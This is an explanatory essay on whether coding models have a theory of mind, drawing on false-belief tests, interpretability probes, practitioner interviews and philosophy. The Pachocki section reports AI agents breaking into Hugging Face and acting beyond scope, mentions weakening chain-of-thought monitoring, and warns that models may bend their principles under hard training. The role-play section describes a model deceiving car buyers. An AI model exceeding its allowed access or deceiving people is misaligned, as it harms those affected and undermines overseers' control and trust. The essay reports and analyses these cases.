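# Do code-generating AI systems have a theory of mind, and in what sense is their intelligence alien?

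## What theory of mind means, and what a code-generating model does

A code-generating model is a language model that writes computer programs, whether its developers trained it mainly on code or on text of all kinds. A coding agent is such a model running in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. People who build and use these systems sometimes say that the systems understand what a programmer thinks and wants, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. They also sometimes describe the systems as alien minds. Each description can mean several things, and evidence that it is true in one sense may not be evidence that it is true in another.

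The interest in theory of mind is partly practical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers in human-computer interaction have long assumed that a computer system with some form of theory of mind would be better at predicting people's reactions and adapting to them.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain what they do. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a belief or an intention directly, and because inferences about such states yield predictions about behaviour. Their definition does not require the theory to be complete or good.

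Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get at bananas beyond his reach, and after each tape she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff conceded that the experiment could not exclude explanations other than Sarah understanding what the man wanted. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events by association, or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would do, which they called empathy. A further test was evidence against empathy. Sarah picked the good outcome on all eight trials when the tape showed her favourite trainer, but on only two of eight when it showed a man for whom she had shown no affection.

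Premack and Woodruff also noted that empathy is a partial theory of mind, which covers what another individual wants but not what that individual knows. They guessed that inferences about wants come before inferences about knowledge, both across species and as a child grows up. Similarly, a programmer's request usually states what she wants but seldom what she believes.

*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) recounts a difficulty in testing for the attribution of beliefs, which Daniel Dennett and other commentators raised about the chimpanzee study. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket and a hungry person walks in. An onlooker who predicts that the person will look in the basket may be thinking only about where the chocolate is. A prediction based on the person's belief differs from one based on the facts only when the belief is false.

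Wimmer and Perner built the false-belief test on this point in 1983. In the best-known version, a child watches a boy called Maxi put chocolate in a blue box and leave. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green box. The child then has to point to where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the blue box, because it depends on what Maxi wrongly believes and not on where the chocolate is. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological adaptations, reproduces the study's abstract. No child aged three to four pointed correctly in both of two stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting does not explain most of the middle group's errors, because the child had lost track of the original location in only about a fifth of them.

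In a follow-up question, children had to say where the boy would send a rival he wanted to deceive. He thinks the chocolate is in the blue box, so he will point to the green one, accidentally revealing its true location. Of the children who had passed the main question, 85% answered both this question and a matching one about a friend correctly. They worked out what the boy would do by combining his belief with his intention. The lecture notes *Knowledge of Mind* cite a later analysis of 178 papers that confirmed the main finding.

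The test has known weaknesses. With two boxes, a child who reasons only that Maxi did not see the move, and so will get it wrong, can pass by picking the one wrong box. This shortcut fails when there are more than two locations, and the science-news site Medical Xpress (2021) reports that children do not reliably pass that version until six or seven. Bloom and German make two further objections. First, passing also takes memory, attention and an understanding that the question is where the character will look, not where they should, so a child can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. Second, theory of mind involves more than understanding false beliefs. They cite an experiment in which two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and gestured towards it more often if their parent had been absent when it was put there. They conclude that failure reveals little, but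 that success by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be a major finding. Whether success by a machine would matter as much depends on how the machine arrived at its answers.

### How a model comes to write code

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). In the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over a vast body of text and code and adjust the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. To generate a program, software draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

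Two further kinds of training turn this predictor into an assistant. In instruction training, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses, and often reward responses that human raters prefer. This encourages responses that fit what the requester wants. In test training, the model writes a program, a computer runs tests on it, and the developers' algorithm makes successful outputs more probable. A program that passes is rewarded whatever anyone believes about it, although the tests reflect someone's idea of what the program should do.

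In the agent loop, the model writes a command, such as one to open a file. The surrounding software runs the command and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it writes that it has finished. The loop adds no new kind of mental mechanism, and no part of it is set aside to represent the programmer's beliefs. A builder can add such a part, called a user model, which stores information about the person the system is working with, such as their goals, knowledge and preferences.

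Richards and Wessel (2024), in *What You Need is What You Get*, built an assistant of this sort for explaining code. One prompt had the language model list questions about the user that mattered for the reply. Another had it answer them from the user's perspective, using the conversation so far, and a last prompt had it write an explanation based on those answers. The trial used GPT-3.5, now an old model, and had only 14 participants, all novices. Modeling the user this way made no significant difference to comprehension quiz scores across the whole group. It helped the eight participants who never phrased their questions as hypotheses about the code, but Richards and Wessel split the group that way only after seeing how people had behaved.

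*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that training on next-token prediction encourages a model to keep track of people even without any such addition, and illustrates the argument with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, whose type is not stated. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but to predict the next sentence of an article well, a model has to infer from the earlier ones which type of author probably wrote it. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small network on them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the type who believes everything.

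Andreas's own cases are not about code, but his argument can be extended to it by analogy, since code has authors too. Suppose a beginner thinks that Python numbers the items of a list from 1, when it numbers them from 0. Having written `items[1]` under the comment "first item", the beginner will probably write `items[2]` for the second. A model whose predictions reflect this misconception is penalised less here than one that predicts correct code. The analogy is imperfect, because a file in a large project often has many authors, so the beliefs behind it may be less consistent than those behind an article. Training a model to pass tests also favours the program that works over the one its author would have written.

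### An invented example: the function that no longer returns UTC

In an invented example, Dana maintains a dashboard that shows event times to staff in Berlin. She wrote its display code around a function that returned UTC, the reference time used to define time zones. Her code adds Berlin's offset from UTC, which is two hours in summer and one in winter. Last week her colleague Ravi changed the function to return Berlin time, and Dana does not know. In summer, a meeting at 12:00 UTC starts at 14:00 in Berlin. The function now returns 14:00, Dana's code adds two hours, and the dashboard shows 16:00. Dana asks a coding agent to fix a display bug that makes events appear two hours late.

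An agent that tracked only the request would fix the symptom by subtracting two hours in the display code. The dashboard would then be right until the clocks change. In winter, Dana's code adds only one hour but the patch still subtracts two, so every meeting would appear an hour early.

Suppose instead that the agent tracked only the file. It would read the current function, see that the conversion is redundant and delete it. The repair would be correct and the tests would pass. But Dana would still think the function returns UTC, so when she writes the reminder e-mails next week, she would add the offset again and create the same bug there.

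An agent that also tracked Dana's mistaken belief could predict what she will write next. The conversion makes sense only if its author thought the function returned UTC. The version history shows that Ravi changed the function later, and Dana probably wouldn't call this a display bug if she knew about his change. She is in the same position as Maxi, with Ravi in the role of Maxi's mother. The agent could tell her what Ravi changed, ask whether to restore UTC or drop the conversion, and check her other files for the same mistake.

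In *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum propose that a theory of mind is a kind of programming language, and illustrate this with a real one called memo. In memo, a `knows` statement records that one agent is correctly informed of another's choice. A `thinks` statement opens a separate model of the world as that agent sees it, which may differ from the world in the main program. Without `thinks` and its companion `observes`, the language can still handle many social situations but cannot express a false belief. The file-only agent lacks an equivalent of these statements, so it can represent what Ravi's function returns but not Dana's false belief about what it returns.

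Telling Dana about Ravi's change would not prove that an agent represents her belief. It may only have learned that helpful reviewers mention recent changes. A better test would keep the file and the request the same but vary what Dana has seen. If the history shows that she approved the change herself, she does not need to be told about it, and an agent that tracks beliefs should respond differently. Even then, a sceptic could suspect behaviour-reading, which means predicting behaviour from learned regularities without representing mental states. Call (2001) describes a similar, long-standing dispute over whether chimpanzees attribute mental states or just learn cues.

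### Three claims that share one name

Someone who says a coding system models minds may be making any of three claims. The behavioural claim is that, across many varied cases, the system behaves as if it models minds, as the belief-tracking agent did for Dana. The representational claim is that the system has internal representations of mental states, which drive its behaviour. The understanding claim is that the system understands minds as people do.

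Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute over language models to a confusion between matching people's answers and matching the computation by which people reach them. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot. With a dot on its forehead and a mirror in front of it, the robot would pass a classic test of self-recognition without recognising itself. Studies using false-belief stories have produced evidence both for and against theory of mind in language models. Hu and colleagues think both sides can be right, because most of the favourable results concern answers and most of the unfavourable ones bear on the computation.

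Their strictest reading requires a theory-like computation, in which the observer has a model of how mental states cause actions and runs it backwards to infer mental states from actions. The usual formal version is Bayes' rule, P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief). In an example with made-up numbers, the prior probability that Dana holds the UTC belief is 0.2. Someone with that belief adds the offset 90% of the time, and someone without it adds it 5% of the time. Once the observer sees the offset in her new code, the probability that she holds the belief rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 0.82.

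Whether people do anything like this is unsettled. Hu and colleagues list two rival accounts, in which people either simulate the other person using their own decision-making or map visible features directly to a mental attribute. The understanding claim therefore compares models with a human process that psychologists have not yet established. The representational claim avoids this problem because it requires only that something inside the network represent Dana's belief and function as a belief, whatever the computation.

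### Looking inside a network

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside its network. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. At any given point they form a long list, or vector, which changes with every token, while the weights stay fixed after training.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to extract specific information from a network's activations. In the simplest case, it multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Andreas trained a linear probe on his toy network's activations halfway through each article, and it identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on articles not used to train it. The activations contained the author's type even though the network had never been given labels for it. But a probe can also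 find information that the network never uses.

Researchers address that worry with a causal intervention, in which they change the activations and observe whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for articles by the first type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

A feature is a direction or pattern in activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. In an early case that Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 internal units on 82 million product reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable. It predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy, and the researchers controlled the tone of the network's generated text by fixing the unit at an extreme value. A feature may also be a direction that spans thousands of units.

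To test Dana's agent, researchers would need a probe that distinguishes cases where the programmer believes the function returns UTC from cases where she doesn't, with the same file in both. They would then shift the agent's activations along the direction the probe found. If the representational claim is true of this agent, the shift should change its message to Dana but not its account of what the function returns.

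### Four senses of "alien"

When people call AI "alien", they may mean at least four things. They may mean that it is poorly understood, which research could change without any change in the system. They may mean that it works by non-human mechanisms, which is also true of a pocket calculator, a device people understand well. They may mean that it uses concepts people lack words for. For example, a probe might find a pattern that reliably affects the code a model writes but that no programmer can name. Or they may mean that it has an unfamiliar mix of strengths and failures, as when a system finds an obscure timing bug in seconds but overlooks that the person who reported it had misread the specification.

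A system can be alien in one of these senses without being alien in the others. One with non-human mechanisms could have ordinary strengths and failures, and one that nobody understands might work much as people do. Being alien also doesn't rule out theory of mind. A network could represent Dana's false belief, and act on that representation, through a computation with no counterpart in the human brain. Its mechanisms would be alien, but it would still satisfy both the behavioural and the representational claim. Only the understanding claim would be in doubt, and how much would depend on how closely "as people do" ties understanding to the human way of computing it.

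## What people who build and use coding models say about them

Practitioners who use the phrase "theory of mind" mostly say that models lack it. On 17 June 2026, Mechanize (2026) posted on X that "poor theory of mind" is a major reason why models are not yet good software engineers. The company wrote that models can fix a specific, reproducible bug but struggle to anticipate what users want. Mechanize builds reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated jobs with automatic grading, and sells them to AI labs for training models.

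Mechanize's staff are saying that, on many tasks, models don't act as if they model people's minds. This behavioural claim doesn't establish what is inside the network. The staff talk mainly about the people who will later use the finished software, whereas the Dana example was about the programmer who typed the request. An agent could model one group well and the other badly.

### Users who do unexpected things

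In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a recorded conversation among Mechanize staff, chief technology officer Ege Erdil describes a person logging in to a website who forgets that her clipboard holds a huge document. She pastes it into the password box, and the site hangs. Erdil thinks a model would never foresee this by itself, and would guard against it only if people had already run into the problem and settled on a standard fix that the model could have learned in training.

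The person logging in has a false belief, much like Maxi's, about what is on her clipboard. But a developer can protect the site by limiting the length of the input, without considering anyone's beliefs, and a model that has learned the standard fix does the same. The quality of the code is therefore weak evidence of whether its author modelled the user, or was able to.

The staff's larger example is a test in which models get 24 hours to write an emulator, a program that imitates an old Nintendo console called the Game Boy Advance. The models can consult a perfect reference emulator to see the correct output for any input. According to Stephen Yang, a senior engineer at the company, most models write tests that only start a game. More sophisticated models, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, may press a button to get past the start menu, but none of them plays the games. Their emulators typically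 boot well but run poorly once play begins.

Yang's colleague Max Niederman presents this as an inability to test software as a user would. That may be right, but recognizing that people play games on a games console doesn't require a subtle understanding of minds. A model could represent that fact and still test badly because its training rewarded quick success on simple tests, or because it is poor at playing games. The emulator test shows that the models check their work badly, but not whether poor theory of mind is the reason.

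Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) described much the same gap a year earlier in *How to fully automate software engineering*, without using the term. Developers can easily grade whether an agent's code passes a good set of existing tests, but find it far harder to grade how well the agent follows open-ended instructions from a customer who has no full technical specification in mind. If training improves the skills developers can grade, models will fall behind on other skills.

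ezyang (2026), in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, gives a small example of an instruction that leaves the important part out. A programmer asks a coding agent for a calculator that runs from the command line. If she only wants a short script, she will be appalled to find that the agent has also started on automated tests, crash reporting and a system for collecting usage data. If she plans to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The request is the same both times, so the agent has to infer her plan or ask about it.

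That requires understanding what she wants, but not recognizing a mistaken belief. Researchers who build coding agents sometimes use "theory of mind" in this narrower way too. The definition in *ToM-SWE* (2025) lists goals, preferences and intentions, but not beliefs.

In *reading the room*, pashpashpash uses "theory of mind" more broadly. pashpashpash builds persistent agents, which are assistants that keep running and contact people through work chat and private messages, and argues that these agents are limited by their theory of mind, not by reasoning or tool use. The hardest part, on this account, is keeping track of what the agent, its user and everyone else in the channel each know, so that the agent doesn't mention a confidential deal in front of the wrong people. This use of the term covers knowledge as well as wants, so it is closer to what Premack and Woodruff meant.

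The evidence pashpashpash cites is about office work, not code. In a Microsoft benchmark called CI-Work, leading models shared information inappropriately at rates between 15.8% and 50.9%. But an agent that leaks information may have lost track of who knew what, or it may have kept track and disclosed the information anyway, and only the first is a failure of theory of mind.

### How the builders of Copilot and Codex describe them

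The people behind two of the best-known coding systems make more modest claims. Nat Friedman, who ran GitHub when it built Copilot, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2023 that Copilot's first prototype was a chatbot for programming questions. Roughly a quarter of its answers were excellent, he said, and the rest were useless. The team eventually settled on auto-complete, which suggests code as a programmer types, and used a simple rule to decide how much to suggest. If the cursor was at the start of a block of code, Copilot offered the whole block, and otherwise it finished the line.

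More than 60% of the GitHub engineers who installed an early version of Copilot were still using it after 30 days. In his account of how Copilot came about, Friedman doesn't claim that it modelled the programmer's mind. The tool used the position of the cursor to determine how much help to offer, though a user might well have thought it sensed how much she wanted.

Alex Graveley, Copilot's chief architect, said in No Priors' *Alex Graveley, Chief Architect GitHub Copilot, Founder/CEO Minion.AI* (2023) that the models are "really great at finding patterns". He said this in passing, just after a host had remarked on being able to write in programming languages without knowing their syntax, so it is weak evidence that he was denying that they model minds. Finding patterns also doesn't exclude representing beliefs, as Andreas's toy network illustrates.

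Graveley also said his team measured progress using public projects that came with their own tests. They deleted the bodies of functions the tests covered, asked the model to rewrite them and ran the tests again. The share of rewritten functions that passed rose from under 10% to over 60%. This measures whether the code works, regardless of what its original author was thinking.

Before Copilot, Graveley had worked at Magic, a text-message assistant service where people handled the requests. He found that customers were hard to understand and could change the goal entirely when a job was 99% done. A fair judgment of how often a model misreads its users would therefore compare it with a person in the same position.

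Thibault Sottiaux heads Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *How OpenAI's Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, a February 2026 interview with Every, he said that when his team optimises too hard for following instructions, the model can fixate on particular words or "misunderstand intent in ways humans wouldn't". He sometimes makes a typo in a request and finds it in the finished file, although he had obviously meant the name of an existing class.

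Sottiaux doesn't use the term "theory of mind", but he describes a failure to act on an obvious intention. The failure also fits the fourth sense of "alien", an unfamiliar mix of strengths and failures, since a capable human engineer would be unlikely to copy the typo. His explanation leaves it unclear what the model lacks, because heavy training in literal obedience might produce this behaviour even in a model that had worked out what he meant. Bloom and German made the same point about children's failures.

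Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its work on language and code generation, comes closest to the representational claim. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Wojciech Zaremba*, recorded in the days of GPT-3, he said that agents trained to play the team video game Dota very likely had "a symbol for other agents", along with expectations about them. He immediately added that he might be anthropomorphizing too much. A network could have a symbol for another player without having one for what that player believes, and these agents did not write code. He also said that GPT had learned from the experience of humanity rather than that of a single person, and he called it a chameleon that takes on whatever character fits the context.

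### Mental models of the program

Zed, a company that makes a code editor, has argued that language models can't really build software because they can't maintain clear mental models. It says a good engineer keeps one mental model of the requirements and another of what the code actually does, compares them, and then changes the code or the requirements. According to Zed, a language model acts as if its code works. When a test fails, it can't tell whether the code or the test is wrong, and sometimes it deletes everything and starts again.

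Neither of these is a model of a person. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, discusses a related complaint. He reports that many people think language models can't form a "theory" of a program, which is Peter Naur's term for a programmer's grasp of what the program is for and how it works. This kind of theory is about a program, whereas a theory of mind is about what someone believes, wants or intends. The agent in the Dana example that tracked only the file understood the program well but didn't know what Dana believed. Another agent might work out exactly what she believed and still misunderstand the code.

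The two kinds of model overlap in the requirements, since a requirement records what somebody wants. But once it is written down, an engineer can check the code against it without thinking about the person who wanted it. So even if Zed's argument is sound, it largely leaves open whether coding models have a theory of mind. Its conclusion that models "cannot build software" also looks too strong given Mechanize's test, in which they build emulators that boot real games, even if the games then play badly. Zed itself said the limits might not last.

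### A substance, a tool and a person

Friedman used the word "alien" in the same 2023 interview. "An alien substance has landed on Earth," he said, and people were trying to figure out what they could build with it. He said nobody really knows what a model can do until they get their hands on it, and he thought even OpenAI had been surprised by how fast ChatGPT grew. This is "alien" in the first sense, poorly understood, and it doesn't imply a mind, since Friedman was describing a substance. Graveley didn't use the word, but he similarly said that even the best people can't explain what will happen as models get bigger.

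In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote of a "powerful alien tool". Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about working with AI, prefers "alien person". The two phrases suggest different ways of working with a model. People learn to operate a tool by trying it out, whereas they get on with a person partly by considering what that person knows and wants. Neither phrase shows which approach better predicts what a coding model will do.

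Practitioners disagree about whether to anthropomorphize LLMs. In July 2025, Goedecke answered Halvar Flake's post "A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs" with one called "Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs".

### Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*

The most developed statement is *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published on 6 September. After the title, he uses the word "alien" only once, when he warns of "an alien intellect exceeding our own". He doesn't define it, so readers have to infer its meaning from his argument.

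Pachocki says AI is "grown more than designed", because developers repeat a simple optimisation step many times with an enormous amount of computing power. The result is a very complex system that works through abstract concepts and can simulate aspects of human behaviour. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. The results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. He adds that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading a model's chain of thought to monitor it.

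He then argues that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, nobody can assume that it will follow human principles in its behaviour by default, or generalise from them as people do.

The first part supports calling AI alien in the sense of poorly understood, and Pachocki is well placed to know. But the comparison with neuroscience makes the title harder to justify. A human brain also grows without a designer, and no one can fully describe how it works as a whole, so by the same standard human minds would be alien too.

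The argument therefore depends on the difference between the two processes. Pachocki says only that nobody can assume models generalise as humans do, which is weaker than saying that they don't. This weaker claim is reasonable, especially since he also says the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation. But different processes can produce similar results, as when octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes. Unlike an actual alien, a model has also learned from vast amounts of human writing, which could give it human-like concepts. One of the two families of alignment methods Pachocki describes tries to use what a model learned from such data. He warns that this can fail if developers then train the model hard on very difficult objectives, because it may learn to bend its good principles to reach the goal.

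His main concrete example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He reports that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and violated the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. This looks like patchy generalisation, but it is less clear that it looks inhuman, since people who would never lie to a colleague sometimes read files they shouldn't. To show that the agents generalised in a non-human way, researchers would have to compare them with people under similar instructions and pressure.

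Pachocki also says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, which is a reason to expect an unfamiliar mix of strengths and failures. In programming, it is easier to measure whether code passes a test than whether a model understood a vague request. Erdil and colleagues described the same imbalance, and Pachocki's agreement lends their account some support because OpenAI doesn't sell training environments. Pachocki doesn't claim that models use concepts people have no words for.

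He doesn't mention theory of mind either, but he wants AI systems to have something like it. He uses "goal alignment" to mean getting an AI to try to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes trying to understand people's objectives. He writes that truly caring about a goal requires trying to infer the intent and values behind it. So he sees no conflict between calling a system an alien mind and training it to model the people it works for.

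### How far to trust testimony

People who build and use coding models see much that outsiders don't. Andrew Ambrosino, who works on the Codex app, said in the interview with Every that he writes 99% of his code with it, and Pachocki has access to unpublished results. Someone who works with a system all day will come across failures that no existing benchmark covers, such as a typo that ends up in a file. Their testimony is therefore a good source of ideas about what to test, but it is much less useful for distinguishing an agent that represents a programmer's beliefs from one that only reads behaviour.

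Most of these speakers also have something to sell, which affects their statements in different ways. Sottiaux was on a podcast to talk about his product, so his admission that it misreads people counts for more than praise would have. Mechanize has a commercial reason to identify a weakness that better training environments might fix, although its customers, AI labs, can check the diagnosis. Zed argues that the engineer must stay in control, then invites readers to download its editor. Slowing down, as Pachocki urges, would put OpenAI at some disadvantage, but warning that its technology may soon outthink humanity is also a kind of advertisement.

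Memorable successes can also make a system look more reliable than it is. "Every AI product has a fantastic demo," Friedman told Patel, and his own chatbot prototype demoed very well even though three out of four of its answers were useless. Complaints can have the opposite effect. Sottiaux doesn't say how often his typos survive, and Erdil doesn't say how many human developers would have thought of the clipboard.

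It is also hard to talk about a fluent system without talking as if it had a mind. In Zed's article, the author denies that language models can maintain clear mental models, yet in the same passage calls them "endlessly confused" and says they assume their code works. The author presumably did not mean to credit software with feelings or beliefs. Since even a sceptic uses this vocabulary, an enthusiast's use of it is weak evidence that a model has a mind.

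In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova observed 20 people using Copilot on programming tasks in four languages. They identified two modes of working, acceleration and exploration. In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to do next and uses Copilot to get there faster. Their main finding is about how people use the tool, not what they think it understands, but it suggests how the impression of a mind might arise. If Copilot produces the most probable next line and it matches the one the programmer had in her head, she could easily feel that the tool has read her thoughts.

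An experiment could test this. Researchers would show all participants the same code suggestions, but tell half that the suggestions came from an autocomplete tool and the other half that they came from an agent that models their goals. Each participant would rate how well the tool understood them. If the second group gave higher ratings, the difference could only have come from the description, because the code was identical.

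## Philosophical arguments about when a machine understands other minds

Suppose a coding agent warns Dana about Ravi's change, as the belief-tracking agent did. Philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, must be true for the agent to count as understanding that she is wrong. Some think consistent behaviour of this kind is enough. Others think it also matters what produced the behaviour, or doubt that the agent is the right thing to credit with beliefs.

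### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from a method of prediction that he calls the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett then argues that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is a believer in the full sense. Applied to the agent, the argument runs:

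1. A system believes something if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief.
2. The interpretation that best predicts the agent's behaviour includes the belief that Dana thinks the function returns UTC.
3. So the agent believes that Dana thinks the function returns UTC.

One good message to Dana would not establish the second step. Dennett points out that a lectern behaves as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He doesn't count the lectern as a believer, because treating it as one predicts nothing that people didn't already know. Similarly, if an agent describes every recent change to everyone, anyone who knows this habit can predict its message to Dana without crediting it with a belief about her. Attributing that belief to the agent is useful only if it also predicts other behaviour, such as that the agent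 won't explain the change to Ravi, or that it will search Dana's older files for the extra offset.

Dennett also argues that people assume by default that a person knows the relevant truths her experience has made available to her. To attribute a false belief to her, they need a special history that explains it, and most of that history consists of true beliefs. Dana has such a history because the function returned UTC when she learned about it and nobody has told her otherwise. An agent that reasoned about her this way and used the result to predict her next mistake would have a theory of mind in the usual sense.

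Dennett argues that beliefs are a real pattern in behavior, which exists whether or not an observer notices it. He discusses a case from Robert Nozick, in which Martians know enough physics to predict people particle by particle, without ever thinking of them as having beliefs. The Martians would miss the pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with any of countless finger movements and phrasings, and the market will respond in the same way. Similarly, an engineer who calculated every token of the agent's message from the model's weights would miss something if she didn't see that hundreds of other wordings would have corrected the same mistake.

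The pattern can also be too inconsistent to settle what an agent believes. When people contradict or deceive themselves, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. An agent that warns Dana on Monday, then writes code on Tuesday that assumes she had known all along, could be such a case.

### Representational realism

Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible course of a conversation and simply looks up the next one. The intentional stance would predict its behaviour as well as a person's, but few people would say it understood anything. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses this and similar cases to argue that researchers have to examine how a system produces its behaviour. His argument is about intelligence in general. A version for theory of mind would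 be:

1. A system attributes a belief to someone only if it has an internal state that stands for that belief and affects behaviour because of what it stands for.
2. A system with no such state could produce the same behaviour.
3. So behaviour alone cannot show that a system attributes beliefs, and researchers have to look inside.

Grzankowski responds to Microsoft researchers who gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. He argues that when a child points to the right place in a false-belief test, psychologists can infer a thought process partly because they know children's brains resemble adults'. They have no such background knowledge about a language model, which runs on silicon and has learned from a vast amount of internet text. He allows that GPT might have an alien intelligence, but says researchers would then need tests designed to detect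 one.

Behavioural tests can still reveal a good deal about how a behaviour is produced. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, was really responding to unconscious cues from people around him. Investigators discovered this from his behaviour alone, by checking whether he could still answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. No such test could catch Block's machine, but nobody could build it. If an agent's reply depended on only 20 yes-or-no facts about Dana, a complete lookup table would need over a million entries. With 300 such facts, it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

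A real agent therefore has to compute its replies, and Dennett agrees that this constrains what is inside it. A simple thermostat's control mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank. As a device gains more ways to sense and act on its surroundings, it becomes harder to interpret its internal states as being about anything other than those surroundings. Dennett's position is thus closer to realism than it first appears, but a realist still wants evidence that the states exist.

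Grzankowski uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of what makes a state stand for something. Suppose an animal has a brain state that reliably occurs when fruit hangs overhead. Reaching up then gets it food, so learning strengthens the link between the state and the reach. The state now causes the reach because it indicates fruit, and in Dretske's view that makes it a representation of fruit. The equivalent in Dana's agent would be an activation pattern that occurs when a programmer is mistaken and that training has linked to warnings because warnings helped in such cases.

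Two interpretability studies found very different kinds of mechanism, though neither involved minds or code. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. They found a circuit that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process because it involves nothing about giving. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found an internal pattern that matched the state of the board. When they altered the pattern, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Grzankowski thinks this is a real spark of intelligence, if the interpretation holds up. Dana's agent might similarly just copy the name of the last function that changed into its message, or it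 might have an internal pattern for what she believes.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adapt three conditions from work by Harding for calling a pattern of activations a representation of something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing. To check the last condition, researchers could copy the pattern from a session in which Dana hasn't heard of the change into one in which she approved it. If the agent then explained the change to her as if it were new to her, it would be misrepresenting what she knows. This differs from correctly representing a false belief of hers, and a system with a theory of mind should be capable of both.

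### The role-play view

Both arguments treat the agent as the thing that might have beliefs. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think this is the wrong way to describe a language model. They focus on the base model, which is the network after next-token training but before any training as an assistant. They argue roughly as follows:

1. A base model continues a dialogue with whatever the character described so far would plausibly say.
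2. It does not commit to a single character, and it has no beliefs or goals of its own behind the characters.
3. So when it writes as if it believed something, the belief belongs at most to the character.

Their evidence for the lack of commitment comes from the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't choose one, but gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Researchers could similarly regenerate the diagnosis from Dana's agent many times. If the agent sometimes wrote that she believed the function returned UTC and sometimes that she had forgotten about summer time, it probably hadn't settled on either explanation, though an unsure person might also waver.

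On this view, the character of a helpful colleague believes that Dana is mistaken, and the model believes nothing. But something has to keep the character's behaviour appropriate to Dana. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a model plays a dishonest car dealer. Buyer A knows a car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dealer well, the model has to deceive A about the age and B about the mileage, so its output must depend on what each buyer knows. Whatever tracks the buyers' knowledge performs at least part of the function of a theory of mind, even if the beliefs belong to the dealer. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network explicitly represents its characters, so their view leaves the realist's question open.

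*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) combines role-play with the intentional stance. In its example, Callum and Roberta play a bard and a queen. Each keeps a mental model of both characters' psychology, and an onlooker trying to predict the bard's reply to the queen has to attribute mental states to both. A model that plays Dana's colleague similarly has to keep track of what she thinks, even though she isn't playing a part.

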